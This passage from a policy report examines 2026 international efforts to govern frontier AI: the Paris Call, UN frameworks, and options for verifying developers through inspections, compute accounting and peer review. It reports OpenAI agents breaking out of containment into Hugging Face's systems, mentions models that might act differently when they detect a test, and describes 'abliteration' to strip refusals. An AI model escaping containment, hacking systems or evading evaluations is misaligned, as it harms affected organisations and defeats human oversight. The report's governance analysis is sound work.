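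Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a partial shift for Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two countries were still competing over hardware, and the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

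### Europe and developing countries

The EU emphasizes independent evidence more than either the United States or China does. Roberto Viola, the senior European Commission official who delivered its statement in Geneva, called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has a practical interest in both. It already has binding rules for frontier models, and its companies would be at a disadvantage if developers elsewhere could save money by testing less. A shared account of the risks would also help the EU defend its rules against the complaint that they are protectionist.

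But the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Although the delay does not affect the duties on frontier models, it makes it harder for European officials to persuade others that strict rules are compatible with economic growth.

Developing countries want to use AI and help decide how it develops, but many lack the computers, trained staff and committee seats to do so. This helps explain why governments ranked capacity-building first in their submissions to the Global Dialogue. The Scientific Panel describes the AI divide as a gap in both access to AI and the ability to influence its development. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants at a July meeting of policy specialists saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance.

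These governments do not all treat safety as a concern for rich countries. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, spoke before Trump at the Assembly in September and called for regulation of AI and large technology companies. Their votes also matter to anyone who wants the UN to do more on frontier safety. A government that can't afford the computing power to run a small model has little reason to use its influence to support a test for the largest ones, unless the proposal also offers training or a role in writing the test.

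ITU's AI for Good Global Commission brings developing countries together with AI companies. Its roughly 44 members include leaders from Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July 2026, the commission made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. That is a reasonable choice for ITU, but it means frontier developers have joined a UN-backed body whose main focus is not the safety of their models.

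### What the Paris Call promises

France instead asked governments and developers to sign the same text. President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants, many by video, on 9 November 2026. The resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) is a voluntary declaration on frontier models.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society bodies, including Bengio's organisation, LawZero. The declaration remained open to new signatories, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It lists nine companies and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, without giving a reason.

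Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although Bessent took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is named in either group.

The signatories promise a common framework, supported by common technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should focus on loss of control and on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This focus is much closer to frontier safety than anything in the Seoul Statement a year earlier. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which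 could include testing tools and red-teaming methods.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to having mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is one of the stronger promises because it applies before a model reaches the market, but it can't cover copies of an open model that others have already downloaded. The developers acknowledge the related problem of "abliteration", altering a model's weights to remove its refusals, but don't commit to a remedy.

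Other promises are weaker than they appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which apparently they would often judge themselves. All signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In the United States, where the government's framework for frontier models is voluntary, this commitment may add little to what Anthropic and OpenAI already do. The Call sets no deadlines or shared limit on risk.

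The signatories will share information about incidents and explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on them would help. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could reveal problems that a company would prefer to hide. The French and Dutch versions of the text list verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it.

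### Rivals to the UN or sources for it

The table compares the four arrangements as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| | UN track | World AI Cooperation Organization | US–China dialogue and channel | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 193 states | 29 signatory states, including China | Two states | Nine states on the longer list, plus companies and civil society |
| Frontier developers | Can attend the Dialogue; none spoke in its safety session | No announced role | No announced role | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed; Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not |
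| Obligations | Non-binding; none on developers | General aims for cooperation between states | To hold talks and report serious incidents, without a public definition | Voluntary promises on evaluation, disclosure, shutdown and incident sharing |
| Checking | None | None announced | None announced | Outside evaluation of models where appropriate; nobody checks whether signatories keep their promises |

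The smaller forums compete with the UN mainly for governments' attention. A foreign ministry with two AI specialists can't prepare properly for meetings in Geneva, Shanghai and Paris in the same few months. The forums may also produce incompatible definitions. If "serious incident" means one thing in the US–China channel and another among the Paris signatories, a developer may report an event to one group and not the other. A company that has signed the Paris Call could also cite it to argue that the UN doesn't need to do more.

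The UN and the forums compete less over the actual work, because the UN does not test models or run an alert system. The forums could help it with both. The public repository in the Paris Call could hold test results, which the shared standards database has no place for. Governments could also bring a common definition of an incident from the US–China talks to the Global Dialogue. Countries that the United States and China would not think to warn could then use the definition in their own reporting systems.

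The Paris signatories could also turn their reporting format into an international standard. Canada's or Japan's national standards body could propose it to SC 42, and other signatories could nominate experts. American and Chinese experts could then amend the draft, even though their governments did not sign the Call. This would give the format broader support and might make it acceptable to regulators who did not take part in the Paris meeting.

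Nobody is currently responsible for making these connections. The Paris Call mentions the Security Council's September meeting on AI and the network of government testing institutes, but not ISO, ITU or the Global Dialogue. Neither the announced aims of the Shanghai organisation nor the US–China announcements provide for sending results to a standards body. The standards exchange, had it been created, would have been a natural place for this work.

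Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 has fewer members than the UN but includes the United States, China, the EU and large developing countries such as Brazil and India. Britain could propose a common format for reporting tests there and ask both the United States and China to support it. The Paris Call did not get both countries' support.

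## Proposals for a UN framework or agency with power to check frontier AI

Even with a common reporting format, governments would still rely on what developers choose to report. An international agency with its own inspectors could check those reports. The advisory body considered such an agency in 2024 because its terms of reference allowed it to make recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new agency for AI, but it decided not to recommend one for the time being.

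### Why the advisory body held back

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI concluded from its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that states had little interest in an expensive one. It also limited its proposals to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

These reasons were specific to 2024, and the advisory body expected its assessment to change if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. It thought that if AI regulation had to be enforceable, some global mechanism might eventually become essential to formalise "red lines", meaning things that nobody may do with AI.

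The advisory body also warned that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that starts after a threat has emerged may come too late. As a compromise, it proposed that a group of experts keep a "watching brief", and it suggested that the scientific panel commission research on when governments should act. Governments later limited the panel to existing research, so it has no mandate to commission new studies on that question.

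The advisory body listed six functions that a future agency could have. The table lists them alongside the closest work that existed at the end of November 2026.

| Possible function of an agency | Closest existing work |
|---|---|
| Write and spread standards and norms for AI safety | ISO, IEC and ITU standards; the EU's code of practice |
| Monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law | The Scientific Panel reviews published evidence on non-military AI; no UN body monitors individual systems |
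| Receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse | The EU requires reports under its own law; the US–China channel is for warnings between two governments |
| Verify compliance with international obligations | None; no treaty limits frontier models |
| Coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after incidents | None worldwide |
| Promote cooperation on peaceful uses | ITU's AI for Good summit and other UN work on capacity |

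The UN is already active in the first and last of these. The other four would require an agency to obtain information that a developer or government might prefer not to disclose.

### The thresholds of 2024 and the evidence of 2026

The advisory body named three developments that could justify starting a formal process towards an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
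- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of emerging "superintelligence", which the advisory body considered absent from the systems of 2024.

The world has probably reached the first threshold, which requires only a prospect. Containment failed at OpenAI, a leading developer, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the Scientific Panel found all three conditions for loss of control in that incident. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Both men have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, but they were also inviting regulation of their own companies.

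The threshold is not an actual loss of control, so the objection that one break-in doesn't make a system uncontrollable, though fair, doesn't apply.

The Hugging Face incident did not meet the second threshold, because investigators could trace the agents to OpenAI. Open models are more of a concern here because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run an agent on rented computers under a false name.

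The third threshold depends on a word that governments have not defined. The advisory body asked only for "indications", and Claude Fable 5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam is one, because the questions come from specialists in many fields and no single person could answer most of them. A model can do that and still be worse than people at other work. Trump's decision to rename AI "super intelligence" is not evidence of whether the threshold has been met.

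No one is responsible for announcing that a threshold has been reached. The advisory body left the decision to member states. The Panel could at least write a brief comparing the evidence with each of the three thresholds, without prescribing a policy.

### What Guterres asked for in Barbados

On 23 November 2026, Guterres asked member states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to the UN text carried by allAfrica. He was speaking at the close of the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. He wanted the framework within a year, and did not ask for an agency. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

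The framework would have less force than its name suggests. Three days earlier, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", according to the UN News preview in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use it to build up their national arrangements for AI safety. Guterres also wants independent and credible oversight. Such oversight is compatible with the framework if the overseers evaluate models and publish what they find, but without a treaty or a national law, the overseers could enter a developer's premises only by invitation.

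The next day he went a little further, telling the Security Council that effective cooperation requires "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua reported, and the safeguards those risks demand, as well as common baselines. He added that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. Much of the speech dealt with other subjects, including autonomous weapons, disinformation and the competition for minerals.

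### The Bridgetown Call to Action and the first responses

More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part in the summit, according to the Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, and had not planned a negotiated outcome.

The summit instead produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua says it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also wanted regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said they urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

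Government capacity matters to frontier safety because a test result is of little use to a government that has nobody to act on it. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

Mottley made the strongest demands. She agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. Such a switch would protect Barbadians from a faulty model they were using, but it would not stop an agent from attacking the bank from a server in another country. Barbados also has little bargaining power on its own, because its market has fewer than 300,000 people.

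European governments were the most supportive. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the leaders of Finland and Norway, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed that call by 20 November. Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders now supported the Paris Call, and that the number of countries supporting it had doubled in two weeks.

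The companies were less united. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread more quickly in developing countries. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown.

The timetable looks optimistic. After adopting the Compact, governments needed eleven months to agree terms for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which has any power over companies. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the United States, which rejects international control of AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) had already welcomed similar speeches in September and asked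 for practical solutions. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

### Civil aviation and access to markets

National authorities certify aircraft, and other countries accept their certificates as long as they meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. In the advisory body's example, a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. ICAO audits how well each government supervises its own industry rather than certifying aircraft itself. A government that doubts another country's supervision can refuse entry to that country's airlines, which then lose the revenue from those flights.

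Macron wants something similar for AI. He told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call. The EU already has the legal power to restrict a frontier model, and its market is large enough for developers to take that threat seriously.

The aviation analogy fails because a foreign aircraft has to land where inspectors can meet it, while a developer can serve foreign customers from its own data centre. The most dangerous period may also come before the developer has any customers, while it is testing a new agent internally. Aviation authorities know what makes an aircraft airworthy, but evaluators haven't agreed which test result should stop a model's release. The advisory body called the comparison imperfect for a different reason. Civilian and military transport are easy to tell apart, but civilian and military uses of general-purpose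 AI are not.

ICAO's division of labour would transfer more easily. A small UN team could review, without seeing any model itself, whether a national regulator had qualified testers, access to unreleased models and the power to stop a release.

### Nuclear safeguards and traceable material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear energy for electricity, farming and medicine, and in return they accept safeguards against its use in weapons. The advisory body counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The IAEA detects violations through inspections and monitoring, and these violations can lead to action by the Security Council.

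IAEA inspectors can account for nuclear material because it is scarce and measurable. A plant declares how much plutonium it holds, and inspectors check whether any is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so inspectors know what size of discrepancy matters.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. They are expensive, few companies can make them, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. But the finished model is a file, so if someone copied it to another country, an inspector at the original site would find nothing missing. The advisory body similarly expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide.

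The politics also differ, because the comprehensive agreements apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would need to inspect the United States and China first. As recognised nuclear powers, these two countries accept nuclear inspections only at sites they volunteer. Either could veto Security Council action against itself, and offering them technology in exchange for inspections would not tempt them, because they already have it. An offer of shared computing power, such as the regional pools that participants proposed in Bridgetown, is more likely to attract countries that have no frontier developer to inspect.

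### Financial crime and peer review

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, has no treaty. It issues recommendations, and officials from member countries review one another's laws and how well they work. The FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks treat customers in those countries with more suspicion, so a listing can cost a country money without a fine.

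An AI version could start quickly. A group of governments could agree, for instance, to require frontier developers to test agents before giving them internet access. Reviewers from two members would visit another member's regulator, read a sample of its case files and publish a report on whether it enforces the rule. Companies would not have to show their models to foreigners.

The Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) lists have consequences because most international payments pass through banks that fear American and European regulators, and AI has no equivalent of those banks. If reviewers criticised the United States for weak supervision of AI, few customers would stop buying American models. Insurers and government buyers might respond to a bad report, but there is little sign of this so far. FATF also included the main financial centres from the beginning, whereas an AI group without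 the United States and China would be reviewing countries where few frontier developers work.

### What checking a frontier developer would involve

A rule might require developers to test whether an agent can break into a company's network, and to keep the agent off the internet if it can. To enforce that rule, inspectors would need to check whether the developer tested the model it is actually using, whether it ran the test honestly, and whether it has another powerful model that it hasn't declared.

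The first question is fairly easy to answer with access. The developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors compare the fingerprint of the model on the test computer with that of the model in use. They also have to check that both run with the same tools and instructions.

The United States and China would both have to trust the testers. The United States would be unlikely to let Chinese officials alone test an OpenAI model, and China would object to American officials alone testing a Chinese one. A mixed team could run the test on the developer's premises, on computers that both sides had examined. The model's weights would stay in the building, and the team would take away only the results. The developer shouldn't see the test tasks in advance, because it could train the model to fail them.

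Undeclared models are the hardest problem. Inspectors would need records of how many chips a developer has and what each was doing, which they could compare with deliveries and electricity use. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can realistically perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days. About 3,200 of them could therefore reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in that time. If a developer had 100,000 such chips, inspectors would have to account for about 97% of its computing to rule out one hidden training run of that size. Faster chips and better training methods reduce the share that inspectors could leave unaccounted for.

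Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to account for the chips used to train AI models in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the declared runs. Governments would also track sales of chips, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

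Mauricio Baker and colleagues were cautiously optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They described six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still reveal a violation. But they found that engineers had yet to build or stress-test some of the technology. Inspectors could use whistleblowers, site visits and electricity records sooner than chips with built-in security features, which would take years to replace those already in data centres.

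Even perfect records of computing use could reveal only that a developer had trained a large model, not that the model was safe. For example, they would not show whether the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

Secrecy is a serious objection, though governments have dealt with it before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, including some in the United States and China. A site that faces a challenge inspection can cover equipment and log off computers that hold unrelated secrets. But in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, arguing that it would endanger commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. With AI, the risk depends on what inspectors see. A fingerprint or a test score reveals little, while a full record of how a company trains its models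 could be worth billions to a rival. Data centres that also do military work would be even harder to inspect, since the UN's new AI bodies may not deal with military uses.

### A UN agency, a smaller club or national regulators

One argument for a UN agency is that AI can harm people in countries that have no say over how it is developed. For example, a model trained in California can damage a hospital in Ghana. Guterres told the first Global Dialogue that an experiment was under way on the world's societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. A UN agency could also employ inspectors from neutral countries, whom the United States and China might accept more readily than each other's inspectors.

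The reply is that legitimacy would not give an agency access. If the United States and China refused to admit its inspectors, it could not examine most frontier models. Setting it up would also take too long. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, the IAEA opened in 1957, and governments settled the standard agreement for comprehensive safeguards only in the early 1970s. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to start now, and can cite the advisory body's own warning about late responses. They still need a proposal that the United States and China would accept, and the caution of Guterres's framework suggests that he doesn't have one.

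A club of capable states could be much smaller and faster than a UN agency. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development, and a few more members could supply trusted testers. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to watch for dangers to the financial system, and the advisory body praised it for being nimble. Clubs can also share sensitive results that no government would hand to all 193 UN member states.

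However, members of such a club might be lenient with one another's companies, and countries outside it would have no way of knowing. The Chinese government would see a club without China as an alliance, and Chinese developers could ignore it. The club could reduce the risk of leniency by publishing its test methods and admitting any country that enforced them. Johnson quotes Guterres as arguing in Geneva that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems. The same would be true of the club's methods if other countries were free to use them.

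Defenders of national regulation alone can point out that it is the only one of the three that already works. The EU can demand information and restrict a model, and the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its latest models. After the OpenAI incident, members of Congress wanted the government to be able to order dangerous AI tools shut off quickly, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). A national regulator can send police, go to court, or correct a bad rule without asking 192 other governments.

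But a government afraid of falling behind may not use these powers. In September Guterres warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). National regulators alone cannot show one another that they aren't taking part in it. Most countries also have no frontier developer to regulate. Barbados has surely made hacking a bank illegal, but if a foreign company's AI agent hacked one there, Barbados could still be unable to find out how the company had tested the agent.

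Peer review of national regulators would require the fewest concessions from the United States and China, because foreign inspectors would not see model weights or military data centres. It could begin without a treaty, with governments that volunteered. The EU would be a useful first subject, since other governments would want to know how well its AI Office uses its new powers.
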